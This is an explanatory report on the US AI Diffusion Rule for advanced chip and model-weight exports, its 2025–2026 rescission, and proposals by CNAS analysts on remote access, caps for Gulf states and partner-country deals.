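# CNAS analysts' support for the AI Diffusion Rule and their proposals after its rescission

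## The AI Diffusion Rule, its rescission and the think tank that commented on it

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was a US regulation on exports of advanced AI chips and the most capable AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, published it on January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. In between, analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, told the Commerce Department that they backed the rule's security aims but saw risks in its design. After the rescission, they proposed other measures.

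*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, explains how export controls work. The Commerce Department keeps a list of sensitive items and can require a license before anyone ships a listed item abroad, sends it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it to a new owner within a foreign country. License exceptions let whole classes of transactions proceed without a license application.

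The government gave its reasons for controlling AI chips in the rule's preamble, which FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reproduces. Officials expected advanced models to support military and intelligence work and powerful cyberattacks, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, and make mass surveillance easier. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, gives the usual reason for controlling chips rather than ideas. Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, is physical and has a narrow supply chain, so a government can control it more easily than know-how, which leaks.

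### What the earlier controls left open

The first AI chip controls, in 2022, covered China and other US adversaries. In 2023 BIS extended the license requirement to more countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Buyers in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore still needed no license. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) describes officials' worry that Chinese institutions were building data centers through shell companies in countries that could still import chips.

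Officials also worried about remote access, the use of chips in another country through a cloud service. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore lawfully rent the same chip abroad.

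Licensing was slow. G42, an Emirati technology company, got its Nvidia chips only after months of negotiation, during which it sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft. The US government considered this a success, but Carnegie judged the method too cumbersome to repeat country by country.

### How the rule worked

The rule replaced this patchwork with a worldwide license requirement, which it relaxed to varying degrees. The figures here come from the rule's text in the Federal Register (90 FR 4544), as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

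Eighteen allies formed the top group: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies headquartered and located there could buy chips without a license once they certified that they would not pass them on. The bottom group consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. BIS would presume denial of license applications for this group, much as before. All other countries were in the middle group and faced limits on quantity.

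BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), a rating based on a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. Carnegie equates the basic national cap with roughly 50,000 advanced chips. That works out to 15,800 TPP per chip, close to the rating of one Nvidia H100. Converted to chips at that rate, the limits for the middle group were as follows.

| Route | Limit in TPP | Roughly, in H100s |
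|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Licensed sales, per country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Licensed sales after assurances from the buyer's government | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Approved national operator, per company per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Approved national operator, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 |

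Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Polish cloud company could buy 1,500 H100s in a year, or 23.7 million TPP, without a license if it signed a statement about where the chips may not go and the seller sent BIS a copy. For 10,000 chips, the seller would have to apply for a license and attach the purchase order. BIS would presume approval as long as Poland's running total stayed under the cap, but this single order would use up a fifth of what the whole country could license through 2027.

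The 60,000-chip order exceeds the basic national cap by itself. BIS would refuse it unless the Polish government had given assurances that raised the cap or the company had become a "national validated end user", a data center operator vetted in advance for one country. An approved operator's allowance stood at 949.5 million TPP in the second quarter of 2025, just enough for this order, and its chips did not count against Poland's cap.

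That status required an arrangement between the two governments and security at the level that US agencies demand of cloud services holding their most sensitive unclassified data. The operator had to remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from its supply chain and report to BIS who its customers were. It also had to show how it could prove that the chips were still in Poland. The text suggests timing signals to nearby secure servers. This is an early example of a regulation including location verification, a technical check that a chip is not somewhere forbidden.

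Cloud companies from the United States and the 18 allies could instead seek a universal approval covering data centers almost anywhere outside the embargoed group. They could place no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. US companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American company with a million H100s could have put up to 500,000 abroad, including up to 250,000 in the middle group, of which up to 70,000 could go to Poland.

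The rule also introduced the first export controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the chips that trained it. BIS would presumptively deny licenses for any recipient headquartered outside the allied group, and it claimed authority even over weights trained abroad if the training had used controlled US chips. The rule exempted published weights and any model trained with less computation than would be needed to match the best published one, so the threshold would rise as open models improved. According to Carnegie, no existing model met the threshold in January 2025.

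The rule only partly covered remote access. Approved operators could not let customers from outside the allied group rent computing power to train a controlled model, but they could let those customers run finished models.

### The case against the rule

The rule placed a considerable burden on American companies. A firm seeking universal approval had to give BIS 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a data center in a new location, account for its chips at each facility twice a year, and keep its server halls windowless. The burden of keeping half its computing power in the United States was harder to judge, because it depended on whether the country could supply the electricity. Egan describes energy and permitting as real constraints on American data centers, and Carnegie, which found much of the rule's conceptual basis sound, thought it made sense only alongside reform of both. Without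 that reform, the quota could have held back total American capacity instead of moving it to the United States.

Allies objected to being left out of the top group, which excluded Poland and 18 other NATO members, as well as Israel and India. Buyers in Poland, Israel and India had until then needed no license for these chips, so being placed in the middle group was a public demotion. India could fairly ask why a country that Washington courts as a counterweight to China should get the same basic allowance as any other state in the middle group. Defenders could reply that few countries had plans for anything near 50,000 chips. That answers the practical worry, but it does little to reassure a government that is planning its industry ten years ahead and had just learned that its access to computing power depended on a list drawn up in Washington.

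The software company Oracle made the most sweeping objection, calling the rule "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry". Oracle and Nvidia both lobbied hard against it. Both companies had sales at stake, but their argument should be judged on its merits. They argued that the rule would hand most of the global market to Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, because most of the world is in the middle group, buyers there dislike caps and paperwork, and China is the only other serious supplier.

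Biden officials had considered this objection at length and answered that China had no chips to spare. Huawei did not appear to have equipped a single data center outside China with its own advanced AI chips, and China was itself stockpiling and smuggling in Western ones. On the evidence of January 2025, the officials' argument was stronger in the short term. Oracle's was stronger over a longer period, since buyers who expect to be rationed have a reason to pay for an alternative even while it is still inferior. Six months later, Egan noted that even close allies were calling for computing power from outside the United States.

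Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, praised the AI Diffusion Rule's approach in the *Wall Street Journal*, and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party urged the administration to go ahead with it.

### The rescission of May 2025

BIS explained the rescission in a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), saying the rule would have stifled innovation, loaded companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS promised a regulation to formalize the rescission and, later, a replacement. According to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for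 the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS elsewhere described the replacement as "a much simpler rule".

CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, noted that the rescission came in the same week that President Trump was in Riyadh and his administration was negotiating to let Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates import large numbers of American chips. The older export controls, covering more than 40 countries, stayed in force.

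Three guidance documents came out with the announcement. The first warned that using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, probably violated US export controls anywhere in the world. The second told companies how to guard against chip diversion, in which legally exported chips are passed on to buyers who are not allowed to have them. The third, on remote access, warned of the consequences of letting Chinese AI models train or run on American chips. It relied on existing prohibitions on certain end uses and users, and added no general ban on renting chips to Chinese customers. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that, once the rescission was official, no US export control would restrict renting computing power as such.

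The official rescission took eighteen months. In June 2025, a Semiconductor Industry Association official was already complaining of uncertainty, saying that some companies had heard they could still use the license exceptions of a rule the government had disavowed, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear, Industry Officials Say* (2025). On February 26, 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule for review, meant to rescind parts of the old framework and replace it with a more streamlined one. BIS withdrew the draft two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

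On May 12, 2026, a year after the announcement, GAO issued a decision that Senator Elizabeth Warren had requested. It found that the rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to rescind it. GAO also found that the blanket order not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The decision mattered to exporters because violations stay open to prosecution for five years, and the law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised them to keep checking their transactions against the rule.

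The formal rescission came on November 19, 2026, in an interim final rule that also introduced a license requirement aimed at remote access. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS removed most of the framework, including the control on model weights and several license exceptions. It kept an exception for chip manufacturing and, more important, worldwide US jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. The government had dropped the rule as policy in May 2025 and never enforced its caps against any company, but the legal rescission came later and was only partial.

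### CNAS and its analysts

By mid-May 2025 the public docket on the rule held 67 comments. CNAS analysts had written theirs in April. CNAS states that it takes no institutional positions on policy, that its publications reflect only their authors' views, and that it does no lobbying. The support for the rule therefore came from named analysts, whose colleagues were free to disagree, and the shorthand that newspapers and opponents tend to use, "CNAS supported the rule", is not quite right.

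Janet Egan is a senior fellow in the center's Technology and National Security Program, and her July 2025 report is the fullest statement of what should follow the rule. She came from the Australian government, where she was a director in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and worked on 5G security, foreign investment and supply chains. In the report, she thanks Erich Grunewald, co-author of the June 2025 working paper on chip smuggling, for comments on her drafts, so the two documents are not fully independent.

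Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, helped fund Egan's report, as the report discloses. CNAS says that it keeps sole editorial control over its work and names all its donors on its website each year. The disclosure doesn't show whether the money affected the report's conclusions, so the proposals have to be judged on their arguments.

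## The April 2025 comment to the Commerce Department

On April 29, 2025, two weeks before the government announced the rescission, CNAS analysts filed their comment on the AI Diffusion Rule. According to CNAS's summary, *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025), they endorsed the rule's "core national security objectives", a narrower commitment than endorsing the rule. They listed four: keeping policy focused on compute, stopping chip smuggling to China, preventing competitors from overtaking the United States, and keeping adversaries from training advanced models through the cloud. They added a fifth, promoting American AI abroad, and urged the administration to pursue all five whether it kept the rule or changed it.

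The analysts wrote that the rule, "despite its risks", could help preserve the American lead. They warned most sharply that even a short pause in controls could set off a rush of stockpiling and smuggling. The worry makes sense, because buyers who expect controls to return will order as many chips as possible in the meantime, and the chips stay useful for years. But the analysts also asked that any revision match the government's capacity to implement and enforce it. That was hard to reconcile with avoiding a pause, which meant keeping a complicated rule in force when it was not clear that BIS had the staff to run it.

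Janet Egan had been just as guarded in January, in the week the rule appeared. In *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule*, by Frazier, Heim and colleagues (2025), a podcast from the legal site Lawfare, she praised the government for publishing its reasoning, since companies that go through US screening of foreign investment usually learn little beyond the decision. She had some sympathy for the critics, who said the rule would erode trust in American technology, but she expected the damage to be small for AI chips because the supply chain is so narrow that no other country would pay to rebuild it. She compared this to critical minerals, where the United States and its partners had talked for eight or nine years about depending less on China but had diversified very little. The comparison is weaker for a country that could order chips from Huawei than for one that would have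 to make its own.

Egan's fellow guest, Lennart Heim, an AI researcher then at RAND, pointed out that most countries had never planned to build anything close to the caps. Egan replied that "perception matters". Governments do use their control of a supply chain to decide who gets what, but normally in private. She was also concerned about enforcement, because BIS was reportedly already short of money and the rule had greatly increased its workload.

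### Compute as America's advantage

The first objective addressed a doubt that the Chinese company DeepSeek had raised in December 2024, that controls on hardware might achieve little if a strong model needs so little of it. Egan cited reports that DeepSeek had trained its V3 model on about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips for about $6 million. The CNAS analysts held that compute was still America's "most defensible advantage" despite such gains in efficiency.

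Egan and Heim had explained on the Lawfare podcast that American developers can adopt more efficient methods too, and have more chips to use them on. Heim added that chips also limit how much a country can use its models after training. Models that reason at length before answering need a lot of computing power, and a record score on the ARC-AGI reasoning test had cost more than $20,000 for a single task. A country short of chips can therefore train fewer models and serve fewer users.

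This is a good argument for a lead in quantity but a weaker one for denying China any particular capability, because better methods reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given level. Controls can delay China in reaching that level, and the value of the delay depends on how the United States uses the time.

### Caps for the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The CNAS analysts asked for better enforcement against smuggling, the second objective. For the third, they recommended keeping "cap-like restrictions" on countries able to leapfrog the United States, and named the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. They wanted small quantities of chips to continue to move easily, so that people around the world would build their AI applications on American technology.

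A licensing officer judges whether one buyer is likely to misuse or divert one shipment. Ten honest buyers in the same country could all pass that test and together assemble more computing power than Washington wants outside its control. A cap on the country's total prevents this. Few countries have the money and electricity to build that much, but the two Gulf states have both. In most other countries, a cap caused offense without changing what anyone would build. BIS could also count chips far more easily in two countries than in well over a hundred, so limiting the cap to those two was consistent with the analysts' advice about enforcement.

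The summary's argument about a country overtaking the United States is weak because it doesn't distinguish between who holds the chips. 300,000 chips held by an Emirati state company pose different risks from the same number held by an American cloud company in Abu Dhabi. Heim made this distinction in the podcast, saying he had more trust in Microsoft building a data center in the UAE than in a state-backed operator there.

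Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), published nine days after the CNAS comment, contains a fuller plan for a revised rule. The plan would keep the tiers but admit more countries to the top one, including Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the whole European Union. India would stay in the middle tier with a higher cap, and governments would be told they could negotiate promotion to the top tier. Large American cloud companies would still have to build most of their capacity at home, but the plan would drop the 7 percent limit on what they could place in any one middle-tier country, on the grounds that it added little to the other security requirements. That change would loosen a limit on American companies in the Gulf, but the paper shares the worry about the region. It warns that overly generous deals could move a strategic industry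 to states that offer subsidies and do not share American interests, and it proposes that Washington demand that Gulf states stop investing in China's AI and chip sectors.

CNAS and Carnegie differed most clearly over the license-free limit for small orders, which the rule set at about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year. The CNAS analysts wanted small quantities to remain easy to export and gave no number in their summary. Carnegie proposed about 300, doubling each year for three years as chips improved. It wanted a lower limit because someone who registered ten shell companies could collect 17,000 chips a year under the rule's exception, compared with 3,000 under Carnegie's initial limit.

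### Whether caps drive buyers to China

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported the rule more strongly than CNAS in a comment filed the same day. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) "strongly supports" the rule and asks the administration to preserve and strengthen it, while the CNAS analysts left open the possibility of modifying it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank with hawkish views on China, also wanted a stronger rule. FDD (2025) asked BIS to define what a country must do to show its commitment to American foreign policy interests, so that partners would know how to qualify for more computing power.

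A comment published by the libertarian Cato Institute took the opposite view. It treated the worldwide spread of American models as a resource in itself, because only worldwide use gives developers global usage data. This is a better argument against restricting access to models than against restricting chips, because, as Heim noted, people everywhere could still use American AI services under the rule. The argument is stronger where a customer needs to run the model on local hardware, for speed or because the law requires data to stay in the country.

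These positions depend on a question that had divided Oracle and the Biden officials, which was whether a buyer who reaches a cap would rent from an American cloud company or turn to Huawei. Heim's figures supported the officials. He estimated that Huawei's best available chip was at least four years behind Nvidia's. Of the 250 models with known hardware in a database of about 800 notable AI models, he found only two trained on Huawei's chips. More than a year later, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) still described a severe shortage of Chinese AI chips for export.

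However, the shortage is weak evidence about supply in 2030, when operators of data centers planned in 2025 will still be buying chips. The case for caps is stronger for the Gulf alone, because two rich buyers with ambitions on that scale could not have filled their orders from Huawei.

### Training models through the cloud

The fourth objective concerned remote access. The CNAS analysts warned that an adversary could rent chips even if they stayed in American or allied data centers. They recommended keeping the rule's control on model weights, which they said "effectively control remote access risks".

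A Chinese company could rent chips in a third country and train a model there, but if the training took more than 10^26 operations, the company could not expect a license to send the weights to China. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would need almost ten months to reach that threshold. The weights of models trained with less computing could be exported freely, and a developer planning to publish its weights, as DeepSeek does, could have argued that the exemption for published models applied. Heim said in January that the rule governed remote access to compute "only a tiny bit". The CNAS analysts were probably too confident in this control.

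They proposed that if the administration dropped the control on model weights, it should make know-your-customer checks a condition of chip export licenses whenever a customer used computing power at frontier levels. This needed no new law. Tan notes that BIS could already attach such conditions to exports of chips to foreign data centers but had not done so. In May 2025, however, the government stopped applying the worldwide license requirement. Sellers could again ship to Japan, Malaysia or Singapore without a license, so for most of the relevant data centers there was no license to which BIS could attach the checks.

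Chinese companies continued to rent advanced chips legally. Tan writes that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data center, and that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell model with a little over twice the rating of an H100. On the same assumptions, INF Tech would need about a year and a half to reach 10^26 operations, and Tencent would need about three months. Japan was in the rule's top group, so the Tencent deal clearly illustrates the analysts' point about allied data centers.

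### Renting chips to China

In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H20 chip to China if it paid the government 15 percent of the revenue. Egan and Heim responded by proposing that American companies rent computing power to China instead. Their proposal was first published by RAND and excerpted in CNAS's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025). They argued that once a chip is sold to China, the seller can't get it back, and nobody outside knows who uses it or for what. A cloud provider that rents out the same computing power can check its customers for military links and cut off those that have them. American companies would also earn money both from selling chips to cloud providers and from renting them out.

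Egan and Heim's August proposal can be reconciled with the April comment, even though the comment's fourth objective was to stop adversaries from training frontier models through the cloud. In April the analysts were defending a rule that would have denied China both the chips and the weights of the largest models trained on them. By August the government had decided to sell chips, and Egan and Heim were proposing an alternative they thought less bad. Both documents include know-your-customer checks. A policy of renting modest amounts of computing power to identified civilian customers, but not for frontier training, would satisfy both.

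The proposal as CNAS excerpted it goes further than that. It would provide China with "the computing power it seeks," and it mentions checks for military connections but no limit on scale. A civilian company with no military connection could therefore train a frontier model, which the April comment was meant to prevent. Cutting off a customer stops only future use, and the provider cannot take back model weights the customer has already downloaded. The control on model weights had covered that risk for the largest models, so the case for renting was weaker without it.

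Egan and Heim also claimed that renting gives continuing leverage, because every renewal is a chance to negotiate, whereas buyers replace chips only every three or four years. But according to Tan, Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's computing power on contracts of five to seven years, longer than Egan and Heim say buyers keep their chips. Renting therefore gives little leverage unless the government requires shorter contracts or a right to suspend service.

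Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) defends sales, arguing that cutting China off from American chips pushes it to develop its own. CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) answers that sales are unlikely to create lasting dependence. Beijing's later conduct supports CNAS. Tan reports that it increasingly required Chinese technology companies to use domestic chips and was unenthusiastic when Washington offered Nvidia's more powerful H200. If China is set on replacing American chips in any case, neither selling nor renting them will win much loyalty, so the case for renting has to rest on control.

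The government continued to allow chip sales to China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for certain chip exports there. Under the rule, a seller could ship no more than half as many of a given chip to China and Macau as it shipped to U.S. customers for domestic use. The buyer had to run "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorized users from accessing the chips remotely. The government had adopted the checks that CNAS wanted, but it relied on Chinese buyers to carry them out, and they have much less to lose than American cloud providers if they ignore misuse.

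### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Commerce finally restricted chip rental itself in the same rule that formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. Chinese companies already needed a license to buy advanced chips for their foreign subsidiaries, as BIS had reminded exporters in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls the new control "a logical extension" of this requirement to chips that such companies rent.

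A supplier now needs a license to ship advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s. An operator in Osaka that rents 700 H100s to a Chinese start-up stays below the threshold, but renting 800 would exceed it, even if the operator bought the chips years ago for Japanese customers, because the control also applies when the use changes. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license to continue. BIS will decide applications case by case, and it exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies.

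The operator has to know who its customers are, including who owns them indirectly, so this is in substance the CNAS fallback. But Commerce set the threshold much lower than the analysts had suggested. They referred to "frontier levels" of use, and 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that had triggered the old weight control. Tan had likewise proposed that BIS examine only clusters large enough for frontier training. The low threshold will cover a good deal of ordinary commercial work, and how much of that work can continue depends on how freely BIS grants licenses. Tencent's arrangement in Japan is about 45 times the threshold.

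The rule also removes the control on model weights that the analysts had preferred. A Chinese company that gets a license to rent computing power, or stays under the threshold, can take any model it trains back to China.

The hard part will be preventing evasion. Tan warned that a customer could hide behind shell companies or spread its training over several clusters. BIS counts data centers together if they are "linked", meaning networked to work as one, which should catch an operator that divides a large customer among its own buildings. A customer who rents 700 chips from each of five unrelated providers is much harder to spot, since each provider sees only its own share. Training one large model across scattered clusters is slow and awkward, which limits the harm, but running finished models that way is easy.

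The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that American companies there are exempt if they file monthly reports. The list bears out the Carnegie Endowment's May 2025 prediction that controls on Southeast Asia would send smugglers elsewhere in Asia or to Latin America, and that Washington would end up adding countries one round at a time. Carnegie saw tiers as a way to avoid this.

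Commerce has done much more to stop Chinese companies from renting chips in foreign data centers than in American ones. BIS describes the rule as aimed at overseas data centers, and Tan had pointed out in May that a chip sale between American companies inside the United States is not an export, which leaves BIS few means of controlling who rents that chip. He argued that restricting foreign data centers alone would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American ones. Egan and Heim might consider that an improvement, since American providers would hold the chips and could cut off access, but adversaries could still train frontier models through the cloud.

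Congress could close that route through the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export control law and had passed the House by May 2026. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, supports the bill but considers the Senate's version too narrow. IAPS warns in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that that version covers a customer who rents bare hardware to train a model but misses the same customer on a managed platform, where the provider runs the hardware. Companies have until January 19, 2027 to comment to BIS on the November rule, and Morrison Foerster advises them to consider addressing the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers.

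## Proposals for exporting chips to partner countries

The week it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced an AI partnership with the United Arab Emirates that was much larger than the rule would have allowed. The plans included a five-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi and, reportedly, imports of 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year through 2027. According to Egan, a fifth of the chips would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centers in the UAE. For every facility it built in the UAE, G42 had to build an equivalent one in the United States. The Saudi deals were agreements between companies, worth over $80 billion. Humain, an AI company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund had just launched, arranged chip supplies from Nvidia and AMD and hoped to develop a 6.6-gigawatt site by 2034.

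Over three years, the UAE would import 1.5 million chips. If they were B200s, G42's share would equal more than 600,000 H100s, about twice what the rule would have let an approved Emirati operator hold in 2027. The American companies would have 1.2 million chips there, and would have needed about 17 million such chips worldwide to stay within the rule's limit of 7 percent in any one country.

Egan discussed the deals that month with The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. She asked how the United States would keep the largest data centers and how it would keep the chips away from China, the biggest trading partner of both Gulf states. She thought inspections and location tracking could manage smuggling fairly well. She worried more about the cloud, because a Chinese customer using a shell company could train a model in Abu Dhabi without moving any chips. Even American cloud companies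 had no legal duty to check closely who their customers were, and she expected such checks to be harder to enforce in another country. She said getting adequate safeguards would be "very difficult but not impossible" and would take a lot of government resources.

Georgia Adamson, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told The Cipher Brief that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, considered diversion easy to handle through security agreements and a "trust-but-verify" approach. She had visited an Emirati data center and found its controls robust in many ways, but nobody had yet worked out how to do the verification.

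### The largest clusters at home, smaller ones abroad

In July Egan proposed a strategy that could include such deals. She agreed with the goals of earlier policy, which were to hold China back and to stop any other country from overtaking the United States by importing chips in bulk, but she called the strategy incomplete. She argued that Washington had relied on restrictions, mostly without consulting the countries they affected, and had given those countries a reason to look for other suppliers.

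She proposed dividing computing power by scale. The largest clusters, which train the most advanced models, would stay in the United States and closely allied countries, while American companies would supply "subfrontier" amounts of computing power to partners around the world. She wanted the largest clusters in trusted hands because unexpected capabilities with military uses are most likely to emerge there. Smaller clusters should spread, she argued, because data centers are expensive to replace, and a country that builds on American chips will probably keep using them.

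Egan cited as a precedent Huawei's 5G equipment, which many countries installed before the United States and its allies recognized the risk. In late 2024, Congress was still authorizing another $3 billion to help rural American carriers remove it. The precedent is a good argument for acting early, but Huawei had cheap 5G equipment to sell in volume, whereas it has few AI chips to spare. Egan acknowledged the shortage and treated it as a temporary opportunity for the United States.

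Egan did not say how large a subfrontier cluster could be, which is the main gap in her plan. She cited estimates of five and eight gigawatts for the power needed to train a leading model by 2030. The Abu Dhabi campus is planned at five gigawatts, and Scala AI City, a Brazilian project she called promising, is planned at 4.75. Either could be a frontier site if it were completed on schedule and used for a single training run.

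Any numerical limit would also need frequent revision. By Egan's figures, the computing power used to train notable models doubles about every five and a half months, while the amount needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. A cluster of fixed size falls behind the leaders, but after two years it can train a model that would have needed eight times as much computing power at the start. Her division could preserve an American lead, but it could not keep any particular capability out of partner countries for long.

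### Terms for six countries

Egan chose six partner countries. She picked the UAE and Saudi Arabia as nondemocratic states with enough energy and money to rival the United States in computing power, India and Brazil as emerging economies that might otherwise move closer to China, and Australia and the United Kingdom as allies trusted enough to host frontier training.

Egan wanted data centers in the UAE to have strong physical and cyber security, know-your-customer checks on cloud users, and safeguards against diversion. She offered the rescinded rule's security requirements as a baseline, which would have kept the operators' duties without the caps. One reason for caution was that G42 had given up its Chinese investments to satisfy Washington, but they reportedly went to another fund controlled by its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who is also the UAE's national security adviser. Egan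 also thought Emirati capital could be useful in poorer countries, where American companies hesitate to build alone. Her model was a $1 billion geothermal-powered data center that G42 and Microsoft were developing in Kenya.

Saudi Arabia had not claimed to be cutting its technology ties with China, and Huawei was its main supplier of 5G equipment. Egan left the amount of computing power to negotiation. She suggested building the talks around other things the Saudis wanted, such as technical training for a young population and help developing AI applications.

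India and Brazil would get individually negotiated agreements. India had kept Huawei out of its 5G networks and banned more than 200 Chinese apps, but it had enabled the smuggling of AI chips to Russia. Egan proposed that the US and Indian governments design an agreement together, with joint work on public services and drug development. Brazil had let Huawei into its networks, partly because the company's equipment cost much less. Large chip exports to Brazil should come with measures to stop China from remotely using frontier levels of computing power, and Washington could offset the restriction by cooperating with Brazil in other areas, such as AI for farming.

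Egan wanted to extend the AUKUS partnership to frontier data centers. Australia and the United Kingdom already share nuclear submarine technology with the United States through AUKUS. Australia has land, energy and remote sites, and has hosted the secret American-Australian base at Pine Gap since the 1960s. The United Kingdom has high energy costs and slow permitting, so she valued it mainly for its researchers and its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.

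Egan wrote that the United States should rely only on these two countries for the most advanced training. The rule's top group included 18 allies, where companies could build large clusters with few restrictions. Her list leaves out Canada and Norway, which have plentiful hydropower, and Japan and the Netherlands, whose cooperation she considered essential to controlling chipmaking equipment. She did not propose forbidding large clusters in those countries, but a government that had objected to the rule's tiers might also object to this ranking.

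Egan also wanted more public financing for American AI abroad. The Development Finance Corporation, a government investment agency, had used close to $50 billion of its $60 billion limit and could not operate in high-income countries, which excluded four of her six partners. She asked Congress to loosen the income restriction and raise the limit. The Export-Import Bank, with $135 billion in financing authority, could lend to foreign buyers of American technology. India and Brazil have the most to gain from this financing among her six countries, since the Gulf states hardly need the money.

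She recommended confidential computing to address partners' fears of American surveillance. It keeps data encrypted even while a chip processes it, so the cloud provider cannot read it. This is in tension with her wish to know what customers are doing. A provider can still check a customer's identity and measure their computing use, but it would find it harder to tell a weapons program from a drug company.

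### From caps to negotiated terms

The analysts' aims changed little between April and July 2025, but their priorities shifted. Promoting American AI abroad was fifth on the April list, but in July Egan built the strategy around it. She also took foreign resentment more seriously than she had in January, when she expected it to do little damage to the market for American chips.

The larger change concerned the Gulf. The April comment had called for cap-like restrictions on the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In July Egan still insisted that neither country should overtake the United States, but she proposed security measures and safeguards without a cap. By then the president had announced the deals, and a cap would have meant reopening them. Security measures can keep Chinese users out of an Emirati data center, but they don't limit how many data centers the UAE builds. After July, the American lead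 over the Gulf therefore depended on how quickly the US government issued licenses and on American companies getting most of the chips.

CNAS analysts returned to promotion in December 2025, when they commented on the American AI Exports Program, a government plan to sell packages of American chips, models and services abroad. CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) describes the competition: Alibaba and Huawei were marketing "AI in a box", which bundles chips, cloud services and trained models for customers with little technical expertise.

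The analysts advised the government to welcome every market but spend its limited money on "swing markets", where private companies would invest less than American interests justified. They wanted public funds to support only exports that would not otherwise happen, which would probably exclude the Gulf deals. Companies' security duties would depend on what they supplied, and selected treaty allies could take part on a reciprocal basis. The analysts also recommended common technical standards so that buyers would not be tied to one vendor, but they hoped American technology would gain a lasting advantage. Both are possible if customers switch between American suppliers, though standards open enough to allow that might also let customers switch to Chinese suppliers.

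They also opposed large sales of Nvidia's H200 to China because the sales could undercut the promotion of American chip exports. China was using nearly all its own AI chips at home. If it could buy American ones, it could export more of its own and compete in the same markets. On March 16, 2026, the Commerce Department invited industry groups to propose export packages, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026).

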